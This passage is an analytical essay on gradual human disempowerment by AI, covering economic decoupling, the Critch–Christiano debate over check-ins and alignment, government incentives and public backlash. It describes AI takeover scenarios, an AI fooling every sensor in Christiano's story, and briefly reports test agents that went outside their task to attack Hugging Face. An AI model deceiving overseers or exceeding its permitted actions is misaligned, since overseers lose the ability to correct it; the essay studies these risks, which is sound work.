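Consumption's share of American output was highest in the Great Depression, when people were poor and investment had collapsed. It later fell by more than 15 percentage points in two years as factories turned to war production. For a few years, a large part of the economy made things that no household bought. The government chose this and could end it, whereas nobody would have chosen the decoupling that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

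These swings are far larger than the early signs of decoupling would be. If the machine-run sector in the earlier example grew from 1% to 5% of output over ten years, consumption's share of output would fall from 68% by less than 3 points. The actual share fell by more than twice that between 1940 and 1941.

No decoupling is visible now. Reuters reports that consumer spending makes up more than two thirds of the US economy and grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the 4.3% for GDP. Over a full year, spending rose 6.1% in dollars, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Consumer prices rose about 3.5%, so people bought roughly 2.5% more.

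But consumption can hold up for a while after labour income weakens. Richer households, helped by rising share prices, have done most of the extra spending, and others have been saving less. McGeever put the saving rate at 3.5% in early 2026, the lowest in more than three years. Share prices had risen partly on hopes for AI, so some of the demand that seems independent of AI may depend on it. By late November, an AI-led fall in share prices had begun to test that link.

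Consumption is also an imperfect measure of what people want. It leaves out public services such as state schools and parks, so if a country moved health care from private insurance to public hospitals, its consumption share would fall even if patients got the same treatment. A measure of decoupling should therefore count public services for people as well as what households buy.

### The investment boom

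Among recent figures, those on investment come closest to what decoupling would look like. By February 2026, four of the largest technology companies had committed to spend around $650 billion on AI that year, according to McGeever. That equals about 2% of American GDP, although some of the money would go abroad. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that from July to September, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in information processing equipment, 9.6% in software and 7.5% in research and development. These categories also include non-AI spending, such as purchases of ordinary office computers and accounting programs.

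Counting AI investment without subtracting imports overstates its contribution to American growth. When a company buys an imported chip for $100, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Suppose AI equipment makes up 2% of the economy and purchases of it grow by 37.4% a year. That adds about 0.75 percentage points to growth if all the equipment is made in America, but only about 0.2 points if three quarters of it is imported. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of AI-related goods surged in the third quarter. By the same rough method, again before subtracting imports, consumption contributed at least 2.8 of the quarter's 4.3 points of growth. Rainey also quotes an economist at BNP Paribas who said that AI supports growth but isn't its only driver.

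Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey writes that investment in data centres squeezed it out, which would be a small instance of spending on machines outbidding people for resources. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates instead, and adds that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. High mortgage rates should hold back building across the country. If data centres were instead taking electricians, land and power from home builders, building should fall most near the data centres, and builders there should be paying more for all three.

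Even a complete account of AI spending wouldn't show whether a new data centre would end up serving people or other machines. If it served people, what it helped to produce should show up in consumption, but this takes time. Suppose companies invest an extra 2% of output every year for five years, and every dollar eventually provides ten cents' worth of goods a year for consumers. After five years, those goods would be worth only 1% of output a year. Consumption's share of output changed by twice as much between 1929 and 1930. An analyst could wait a decade for consumption data to show whether the boom served people.

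A quicker method would be to ask AI companies who buys their computing time and what the buyers use it for. If the share going to AI development, or to firms that mainly sell to other AI firms, grew year after year, that would be better evidence of decoupling than the size of the investment. Some buying within the industry is normal when it is young, just as makers of machine tools also buy machine tools, so the trend in this share would matter more than its level.

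Investors' behaviour is weaker evidence about decoupling. Reuters reports warnings that investment could slow as investors scrutinise the valuations of AI companies more closely. Investors stop financing a data centre if they doubt it will find paying customers, and many of the final customers are still people. This check would weaken if the customers and the funds deciding where to invest were also automated.

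### Who makes the decisions

Kulveit and colleagues think people still make most economic decisions and have handed over only a small part of them, such as product recommendations and some trading and logistics. National accounts can't be used to check this, because they record who paid and for what, but not who chose. A household's $100 grocery order is recorded the same way whether a person or a program picked the food.

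Some delegation is also old, since the two Amazon sellers of the book about flies had handed their pricing to software by 2011. AI systems now write code and do some of the research at AI laboratories. The use of AI for a decision is therefore weak evidence of how much influence people have lost.

Counting approvals would also be misleading. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 purchases a week and a manager approves every one, so that officially a person has reviewed them all. The company could test the review by slipping in 20 bad proposals. If the manager stops 18, the perfect approval record means that the system's own proposals are good, but if the manager stops only two, the system is in effect making the decisions. The size of each decision also matters, since leaving a thousand orders for printer paper to the system hands over less control than leaving it one choice of where to build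 a factory.

Delegation becomes harder to reverse when the people who used to make the decisions have left. A shop that lets software order its stock can quickly go back to ordering by hand if someone there still knows the suppliers. A company could measure this by switching the system off in a few shops for a month and seeing how much they lose. Small losses would mean that staff could still do the ordering themselves.

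The total value of payments between AI agents can grow without any increase in production. If ten agents in turn buy the same $100 of computing time and resell it at the same price, they add $1,000 to the payments between agents, but the computing time is still worth $100. High-frequency traders similarly passed the same contracts around among themselves in the 2010 flash crash. GDP avoids this double counting by including only the value each seller adds.

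The total value of payments by agents wouldn't show whether an economy had decoupled. A long chain of payments between agents still serves a human want if the last buyer is an assistant ordering a family's groceries, and agents within one company could exchange large amounts of work without any payment. To tell these cases apart, a statistical office would need to trace a sample of transactions to their final use and record whether a person set the goal, approved the purchase or could have cancelled it.

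## Whether AI systems loyal to their owners would prevent it

People could hand most economic decisions to AI and still get what they want from the economy, as long as the AI kept trying to give it to them. Intent alignment might therefore be enough to prevent decoupling. Researchers argued about this in 2021 in the comments under Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post includes a story in which a network of automated companies, called the Production Web, leads to human extinction.

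### The exchange in nine steps

Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the AI in this story must be failing its own owners. Christiano gave most of the reasons:

1. Competition forces companies to automate and to produce a lot, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds.
2. A company run by AI that is loyal to its shareholders would automate and compete as hard as any other, then hand the proceeds to them.
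3. If food or oxygen were running out, that AI would warn the board and try to secure supplies, because shareholders need to eat and breathe.
4. The disaster therefore requires AI that fails its own owners.

Critch replied:

5. Alignment comes in degrees, and an AI director stays closer to what the board wants if the two confer regularly.
6. These check-ins slow a company down, so a board that insists on them loses ground to its rivals.
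7. Each board tells its AI to skip them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never strike a bargain.
8. AI that follows its board's instructions throughout can therefore end up far from what the board wanted.

Christiano was not persuaded:

9. A system that keeps its owner content while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a plain case of misalignment, so the disaster still requires AI that fails its owners.

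Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Suppose an AI director warns that skipping check-ins will make its decisions suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Critch calls this system highly aligned because it is doing what the board asked. Christiano compares it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back unless you check in every day. He considers preventing that kind of behaviour a central purpose of alignment research.

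They also disagree about what companies would accept. Critch expects companies to work hard on alignment because they profit from AI that does what they want. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with a story in which shareholders lose everything. Critch answered that companies release a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals, even if they could align it better by waiting. He added that this standard may be much lower than the one needed to keep people safe when every company uses such systems.

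### A million nearly perfect decisions

Critch distrusts the word "aligned" when it is used as a yes-or-no label, and he used arithmetic to show why. One to the power of a million is one, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. On this view, an almost perfectly aligned system could end up far from what its owner wants.

Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the alignment left after the previous one, and a check-in with the board restores full alignment.

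| Decisions since the last check-in | Alignment left |
|---|---|
| **1,000** | 90% |
| **10,000** | 37% |
| **30,000** | 5% |
| **1,000,000** | Practically none |

Critch's figure of practically zero is for a million decisions without any correction. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, a board that checks every day never finds alignment below 90%, while a board that checks once a month finds it at 5%. But if the AI became ten times faster, even a board that checks every day would find alignment at only 37%.

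The calculation also assumes that the errors all push in the same direction. A million errors of size 0.0001 add up to 100 in that case, but typically to only about 0.1 if each is equally likely to push either way. Competition could push errors in the same direction, because a company is more likely to keep an error that saves time or money than one that wastes it. This argument supports Critch's case more than the arithmetic does.

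The figure of 0.9999 could instead be the chance that a decision avoids an irreversible disaster. Later correction wouldn't help, and after 10,000 decisions the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. That holds only if the risks are independent. If only a hidden flaw can cause a disaster, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the system has that flaw, the total risk never exceeds one in 10,000, however many decisions the system makes. Few ordinary business decisions could do irreversible harm on that scale.

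A well-aligned system might also report its own mistakes and help its owner correct them, so that small errors shrink instead of growing. Critch considered this possibility but doubted it would work unless the system was already very close to what its owner wanted.

### The price of checking

Another commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If checking takes much of the human effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects checks to become much harder as AI becomes more capable. Critch may expect them to stay easy but become too slow for a company that has to keep up with its rivals.

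A quick check can become a serious competitive disadvantage just because everything else speeds up. Suppose a company grows by 20% for every year's worth of work it does, and its board needs two days to review that work. If the work takes a year, the review barely slows the company's growth. A rival of the same size that skipped the review would need about 700 years to become twice as large as the company. If AI could do a year's work in a week, the same two days would take up more than a fifth of the company's time, and the rival would be twice as large in about four months.

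This example assumes the company stops working during the review. If it carried on while the board examined the previous week's decisions, it would lose no time, though a mistake might last several days longer. It would need to wait for approval only before doing something it couldn't undo. A loyal AI could also point out the decisions the board would most want to see. The pressure on boards is therefore weaker than the example suggests, unless irreversible decisions are common or the board can't trust the AI to identify them.

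OpenAI's experience in July 2026 fits parts of both accounts. The agents that knowingly went outside their task to attack Hugging Face during tests were disloyal. But OpenAI also did not use its automatic review system on those tests, which looks like a skipped check-in, although the reason may have had nothing to do with competition.

Anthropic decided to delay its next model by six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that a company with a lead has room to do some extra checking alone. But a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it could do so for years.

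### Companies that cooperate against their owners

Critch later gave another reason why AI systems that are each loyal to their owners might collectively fail to serve them. Within each society, some departments and companies specialise in production. They share a simple aim with their counterparts abroad, so they may find it easy to make deals with them. The societies they serve want more complicated things, such as a good life for their children, and find it harder to agree on how to protect those things. Critch feared that the producers would gradually overwhelm the societies that created them, even though each seemed useful enough to its own society to be left running.

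Christiano asked for a concrete example. Suppose the United States and China both have companies that make widgets. For Critch to be right, the two industries would have to cooperate better than the two countries do, perhaps by sharing what they know about making widgets. But an American company that gave its knowledge away would lose out to one that sold it, and the company's American owners would also want it to sell the knowledge. Competition therefore seems to reward the behaviour that serves the owners.

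Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But such a deal would normally benefit both companies' shareholders too. His argument requires deals that help the companies grow while their owners lose, such as an agreement to put all profits into each other's factories and never pay a dividend. A loyal AI would refuse such a deal unless its owners wanted it, so this part of Critch's argument also seems to depend on AI that fails its owners.

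### Christiano's own story

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* a week after Critch's post. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a training objective that accurately reflects what people want, and inner alignment means getting the system to pursue that objective instead of something else it picked up in training. In Christiano's story, inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem and society handles AI more competently than he expects, but outer alignment fails and the result is worse than he expects. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points, so it wasn't the future he thought most likely.

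People in the story train AI systems to produce results that look good. When a system finds a way to make a bad result look good, they install more sensors and use other AI systems to check its work. This succeeds for a while, but machines do a growing share of all work, and human checking can't keep pace. Eventually the machines can deceive every sensor, and nobody can tell a good world from one that only looks good. By then people are dead or have lost all power.

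One reader asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the deception. Christiano replied that the plans would have to be too complicated for people to recognise as bad, even after someone had pointed out every possible catch. They might involve tiny machines that behave in ways people can't predict. He called this one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than what he usually expected, since AI might well solve the alignment problem before events became so hard to understand.

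People lose control in both stories, but for different reasons. Critch's boards could have understood what their companies were doing, at least early on, but they stopped checking because it slowed the companies down. In Christiano's story, people keep checking, and the sensors and occasional audits don't slow their companies much, but what they see is false. An agreement among companies to keep up their check-ins would help in Critch's story but do little in Christiano's, where people would need AI that told them honestly about dangers they couldn't see for themselves.

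Christiano says that every machine in his story is misaligned. Rohin Shah compared the two stories in a newsletter and thought that poor alignment and poor coordination together made each one plausible, and that largely fixing either problem would make it implausible. Critch agreed. He thought too few people worked on cooperation, while companies already had strong commercial reasons to pay for alignment, though he wasn't asking alignment researchers to change fields.

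### Disasters that loyalty leaves in place

Even if researchers solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do exactly what its owner wanted, war would still be possible. In one commenter's version of Critch's Flash War, mostly loyal AI systems that are poor at military bargaining advise their leaders, in good faith, to commit to instant retaliation. More competent AI would make this less likely, but two governments that want the same territory would still have a reason to fight.

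Loyal systems could also exhaust a resource that everyone depends on. Suppose ten companies, each with a different owner, can pump water from the same underground reserve. Each company that pumps earns its owner $10 million but does $30 million of damage, split equally among the ten owners. An owner bears only $3 million of the damage from their own company's pumping, so a loyal AI that considers only its own decision will pump. If all ten companies pump, each owner earns $10 million but bears $30 million of damage, for a net loss of $20 million.

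Kosoy accepted that AI systems loyal to different people could harm one another in this way. But she thought loyal AI could also do much to prevent it, because owners could ask their systems to design new ones that cooperated better. Even an uncooperative system would have reason to make itself more cooperative if it saw a small chance that others would do the same. All ten pump owners would gain from an agreement to stop, but each could still make $7 million by secretly breaking it. They would therefore need a way to check one another's pumps, which loyal AI might help them build.

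### Who the owners are

An agreement among owners protects only the people who take part in it. Suppose $25 million of the damage from each pump falls on neighbours who own no shares, and only $5 million falls on the ten owners together. If all ten companies pump, each owner gains $10 million and loses $5 million, while the neighbours lose $250 million in total. Even if every AI system is perfectly loyal and the owners can bargain perfectly with one another, no owner has a selfish reason to stop.

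In an automated economy, people who own nothing would be in the neighbours' position, like the workers without capital in Hanson's growth model. A loyal AI could advise a person without savings, but it couldn't buy land or factories for them. Christiano's argument therefore applies to most people only if they own a share of the automated companies, or if someone with wealth or power wants to provide for them.

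In the same exchange, Critch thought that people were already on a slippery slope away from their basic goals, because many employees feel that their employers use them for purposes they don't share. Christiano replied that this shows that the economy serves investors, managers and skilled workers better than others, not that companies fail their shareholders. He may well be right, but a system that reliably served shareholders could still treat everyone else badly.

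Even shareholders may not get what they want from AI that is loyal to a company. Another commenter pointed out that a company which maximises its share price can harm its own shareholders, for example by polluting the place where they live. They may also own shares in its competitors. If someone has $100 in each of two rival companies, and one raises its own value by 30% by driving the other out of business, that person's $200 becomes $130.

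Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagined a businessman, Bob, whose AI gives him a thriving business while its own strange values determine the long-term future. Bob knowingly accepts this bargain, though it leaves everyone else worse off. Grace says the outcome required both a selfish choice by Bob and an AI with values of its own. But a perfectly loyal AI could do similar harm if Bob wanted to use resources that future generations will need.

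Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about society as a whole, arguing that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent disempowerment. One reason is that markets have no built-in moral limits and already reward some terrible trades, including human trafficking. More capable AI could pursue those rewards more effectively, and a criminal's AI would do more damage if it were loyal.

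They also argue that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise it closely. That is a weaker answer to Christiano, because people would have less need to supervise AI they could trust. Their suggestion that some AI systems may effectively own themselves is a more serious objection. Software that kept running a business after its last human shareholder had gone would have nobody to be loyal to.

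### Whether good values can compete

Even owners who want to treat everyone well might lose to owners who don't. In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether goodness can compete in a world where researchers have solved alignment. He separates the work people do from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete people at almost every kind of work in the long run. Human values could still shape the future if they directed the machines' work.

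Whether loyal AI systems would prevent it depends on what Christiano had earlier called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources and then spend the resources differently. The loyal company in Christiano's objection does this when it automates as aggressively as everyone else and then pays its shareholders.

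Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Some owners won't lie or cheat, and some will reject a profitable strategy because it causes suffering. People who care about human beings must also protect fragile bodies that a rival could ignore. A company whose owners insist on clean drinking water can't copy a competitor that saves money by poisoning it. Carlsmith thinks these disadvantages are the clearest way to express the worry behind papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

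Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust", which values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The boards in Critch's argument all wish the others would slow down, so an agreement would suit every one of them, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. But a locust wouldn't want an agreement to slow down, because fast growth is what it values.

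The size of the danger depends on how much locusts gain by being wasteful and whether others can defend what they have. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space. If so, locusts could take unclaimed resources but would struggle to seize what others already held. Carlsmith was less willing to rely on defence being easier. He also noted that even locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and that their world might contain some consciousness and cooperation, though he thought it could still be very bad.

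Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like values from spreading. That might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of AI, or restricting growth and military power. Such limits also frighten him, because whoever enforced them could become a tyrant or stop people from learning and changing.

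## Whether governments and publics would correct it

Governments are the obvious choice to enforce the limits on competition that Carlsmith has in mind, since they can tax companies, ban products and use force. Voters, unions and protesters can press them to act, as they did over child labour. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such pressure would work as well against gradual disempowerment. They think governments, like companies, serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need.

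### When a state needs its citizens less

Governments have relied on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance encouraged states to build schools and extend the vote. They say it affected autocracies too, and that investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations.

The source of a government's money could affect its policy choices. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year and is considering a policy that would cut people's earnings and spending by 10% but raise AI companies' profits by 5%.

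| | Mostly taxes people | Mostly taxes AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue from people** | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| **Revenue from AI profits** | $20 billion | $90 billion |
| **Effect of the policy on revenue** | Loses $7 billion | Gains $3.5 billion |

The same policy now earns the government money instead of costing it money. A government that faces elections would still have a reason to reject the policy, but it would no longer have a financial one. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the financial reason is the more important of the two.

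Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live largely off oil or other resources. Such a government doesn't need to tax its people, who then take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal. They offer this as an illustration and give no figures for the size of the effect.

The comparison is only suggestive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf states had ruling families before they had oil. A better test would follow the same countries as oil prices rose and fell for reasons unrelated to their politics. If Norway is a guide, established democracies may cope much better with this kind of income than states that never had strong elections or courts.

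Even an oil state needs people in its police and army, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced them, the government could lose that restraint too. AI profits can also be harder to tax than oil because companies can move them abroad. Carvalho points out that an AI company could keep its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign branches for using it. A country without large AI companies might then lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return. Its government would still need its citizens but have less money to help them.

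### The loops, one link at a time

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the economy, the state and culture to weaken one another's checks. For example, a company that replaces its workers has more money to influence policy, and friendlier policy helps it replace more workers. The evidence for some of these links is much stronger than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **AI takes over paid work, so governments come to rely on taxing AI profits** | Very little so far |
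| **Governments that rely less on citizens serve them less** | Some historical cases fit, but they have other explanations |
| **Wealth buys policy** | Strong, from earlier industries |
| **Friendly policy makes AI companies richer** | Plausible, but nobody has measured by how much |
| **Governments use AI to weaken protest** | Good evidence from China |
| **AI-made culture weakens organised resistance** | Mostly speculation |

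Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. Carvalho cites research that found rich Americans have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. He expects AI to add a new source of influence. If people lost their jobs, governments would lose income tax just as more people needed benefits. They would have to reach a deal with the AI companies to tax profits instead, and the companies would gain a say in how governments spent the money. The companies could also threaten to withhold their systems from a firm or a whole country, much as workers can threaten to strike.

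In return, governments might exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. Carvalho thinks this could help the companies buy up suppliers and customers until they formed an "AI black hole" that took over much of the economy. The danger would be smaller if anyone could build and run advanced AI cheaply, and he thinks this became more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

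A loop like this levels off if each round of gains is smaller than the last, as with the reactions in Richardson's model of an arms race. Evidence that companies influence policy therefore doesn't show that their influence will keep growing.

The loop between protest and surveillance is better supported, because researchers have observed most of it. According to studies that Carvalho cites, local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which reduces further unrest and encourages companies to develop better systems. China exports the technology to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

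The cultural links are harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread. An idea that ruined the people who held it used to tend to fade as their communities failed. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas, an idea could keep spreading without benefiting any human community.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People shared its conversations widely, and these entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can pass from AI to people and back to AI.

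Carvalho fears that people will retreat into virtual worlds made to suit them, and notes that American teenagers already spend 4.8 hours a day on social media. But people also organise protests on social media, so the time they spend there doesn't show that they have become passive.

Even a successful correction in one area could cause trouble in another. If a government supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, it would gain power over them because it could stop the payments. If it restricted AI-made propaganda, it would gain power over what people could read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The risk is real but not inevitable, since pensioners depend on the state for much of their income, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to anger them.

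### Why a government might prefer to go faster

Governments may not want to slow AI down even while their citizens still have plenty of influence. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no pause followed. Carvalho gives two reasons to expect the same in future.

One is rivalry, particularly between the United States and China. The other is that rich countries have made promises they can't keep without faster growth. He cites a US Treasury estimate that the government's future commitments exceed its expected income by $79.5 trillion over 75 years, mostly because of Social Security and Medicare, its pension and health programmes for older people. Birth rates are also falling, so there will be fewer workers to pay for each pensioner. Politicians who can't cut these programmes may see AI as the only way to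 pay for them.

This second motive could also lead governments to correct some of the harm. A government that wants AI to pay for pensions has to tax the AI companies and pass the money on to pensioners. It would have a strong reason to stop those companies from hiding their profits, but little reason to make them slow down.

### Shulman's case for government action

In the 2021 discussion with Critch, Carl Shulman argued that powerful governments would step in before automated companies could destroy humanity. He estimated the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion together, and China's at more than $14 trillion. Combined, these made up over 40% of a world economy he put at more than $130 trillion. The true share was probably larger, because his world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices while the others are not. AI and computer manufacturing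 were even more concentrated in these countries.

These governments already regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. As in his reply to the Flash War story, Shulman expected honest AI advisers to warn leaders, here about a race that would kill the leaders too. The advisers could also help a government stop a domestic company from seizing power.

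Governments would also have to bargain with one another. Shulman thought this feasible because only a handful would need to agree, and they could give up a lot for safety while staying ahead of everyone else. How long an agreement could last would depend on who signed it. If the leading powers were two years ahead of all other countries and agreed to work at half speed while the others kept their pace, they would stay in front for four years. An agreement that left out a country only six months behind would last one year.

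He compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war rather than limiting climate change. A leader who ignores climate change mostly harms other people, many of them not yet born, but a leader who starts a nuclear war is likely to die in it. The comparison has some recent support. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) describes a 2025 RAND report that concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND warned that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access.

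Shulman said his argument depends on the advisers being honest and on small firms or countries not matching the great powers before those powers can stop them. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch estimated a chance of 10% or more that two or more cultures will race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control of its technology until humanity dies out without anyone having intended it. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He had lowered both estimates considerably over about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. His estimates therefore already allowed for some correction.

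By 2024 he had become much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same events, and both are personal judgements, so the increase is hard to interpret.

The disagreement is largely about whether leaders would recognise the danger in time. In Critch's story of cultures A and B, each change is too small to bring the leaders together. Shulman thinks honest advisers would solve this problem, because they could add up the small changes and report where they lead. This is a good answer if the forecast is clear, but a weaker one if the advisers can say only that there is a one in ten chance of disaster in 30 years, since governments have long had similar forecasts about the climate.

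Shulman's argument also addresses only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Leaders have a strong reason to prevent their own deaths, but they may be content with, or even prefer, a future in which everyone survives and ordinary citizens have no influence. Fear of extinction therefore gives governments a reason to prevent the worst form of absolute disempowerment, but little reason to prevent relative disempowerment.

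### Conflict and backlash

Citizens may act before their leaders do. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual decline for treating people as onlookers. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms build up until society collapses. In his view, both include only feedback loops that reinforce the decline and leave out those that could correct it, such as protest, regulation and political conflict.

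His historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He expects AI to divide people in a similar way. Those whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost jobs or freedom could unite against them. Many of the people at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

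Jedlička's main idea is that people can react to a technology before it arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. "Social singularity" is his term for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern it.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps a tight hold on companies, so neither has to follow the United States. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back could become weaker than those that don't. Different paths would then protect people only if the cautious countries could defend themselves and keep up economically.

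Jedlička goes too far when he says the scenarios contain only reinforcing loops. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and revolution at length, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. They also consider the objection that the economy, the state and culture might keep one another in check. But his criticism holds on one point, because they mostly leave out how people would respond as they noticed strikes, elections and other such methods getting weaker.

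Much depends on when people respond, because strikes have less effect as AI does more of the work. If people do 90% of all work and a third of them strike, output falls by 30%. If they do only 10%, the same strike cuts output by about 3%. A few workers in critical jobs, such as those who maintain the power supply of data centres, could still have a large effect, but most people would have lost their leverage.

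Machine-breakers during the Industrial Revolution had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Over the following century, though, European elites accepted wider voting rights and public welfare, partly because they feared revolution. Carvalho stresses that they also needed healthy, educated and cooperative workers. He fears that AI could remove both reasons by making workers unnecessary and revolts easier to suppress. In that case, people would have to win protection sooner than their ancestors did.

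A backlash could also make matters worse. Jedlička says that a failed uprising might strengthen those in power for decades, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest broke out. He also suggests that people may grow attached to AI, which might lead them to oppose any attempt to restrict it. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and the robots comforted them while their mothers were away.

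### Reactions up to late 2026

Warnings became much more common in 2026, but a statement corrects nothing unless somebody then acts differently.

| Reaction | What it changed |
|---|---|
| **AI employees and several executives called for slower development in 2026** | Nothing directly |
| **OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model** | The companies' own behaviour, by their own choice |
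| **Activists went on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data** | Too little to halt the spread of AI |
| **Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023** | How studios may use AI in writing |
| **The European Union and China adopted binding rules** | What companies may legally do there |
| **President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025** | Removed an existing safeguard |

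The writers' strike comes closest to the kind of correction Jedlička has in mind. Writers who objected to a use of AI organised, stopped work and won limits in their new contract. The strike also fits Carvalho's argument, because the studios still needed writers. The binding rules are corrections too, but they don't necessarily address disempowerment. A rule against harmful content, for example, may do nothing to preserve people's jobs or influence.

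The public may also be slow to act on its concerns because many people don't expect to be affected. In a 2023 survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents thought AI would have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. If that gap persists, many people will protest only after losing the jobs that gave them bargaining power.

The danger is also difficult to explain. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, admitted he found it hard to describe specific ways AI could end humanity. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on extreme risks, dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that helps the companies recruit. In October, CBS News headlined a piece on gradual disempowerment *The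 AI doom scenario you've never heard of* and described the scenario in the headline as possibly the hardest to stop.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a similar distinction between sudden and gradual threats, in an article summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. He thinks planning rules, lawsuits and public anger would stop an AI that tried to turn the planet into paperclips. But he thinks the most probable scenario is a slow unravelling through job losses, misinformation, political division and artificial companionship. Courts would have much more trouble stopping millions of separate decisions to replace a worker or confide in a chatbot than blocking a single factory. Most of those decisions would be legal, and many would be welcome to the people making them.

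## Ways to slow or redirect these processes

A single rule can cover millions of decisions that courts can't examine one by one. Stock exchanges, for example, have long had a rule that halts all trading when prices fall too far.

### Pausing the process

In the delay model, a pause stops a harmful change from growing while a slow correction catches up. American exchanges have had a rule for halting the whole market since 1988, but it did not stop trading in the flash crash of 2010 and had done so only once before 2020. The exchanges revised the rule in 2012, and trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

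In March 2020, fear of Covid-19 set off the 7% halt four times in ten days. The table uses figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in 2020 | When trading stopped | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12% |
| **18 March** | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

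On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts could still have worked, because a pause is meant to prevent panic, not a fall that reflects real news. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Neither source is neutral, since exchanges also wrote the Working Group's report, together with a financial industry regulator and with advice from trading firms.

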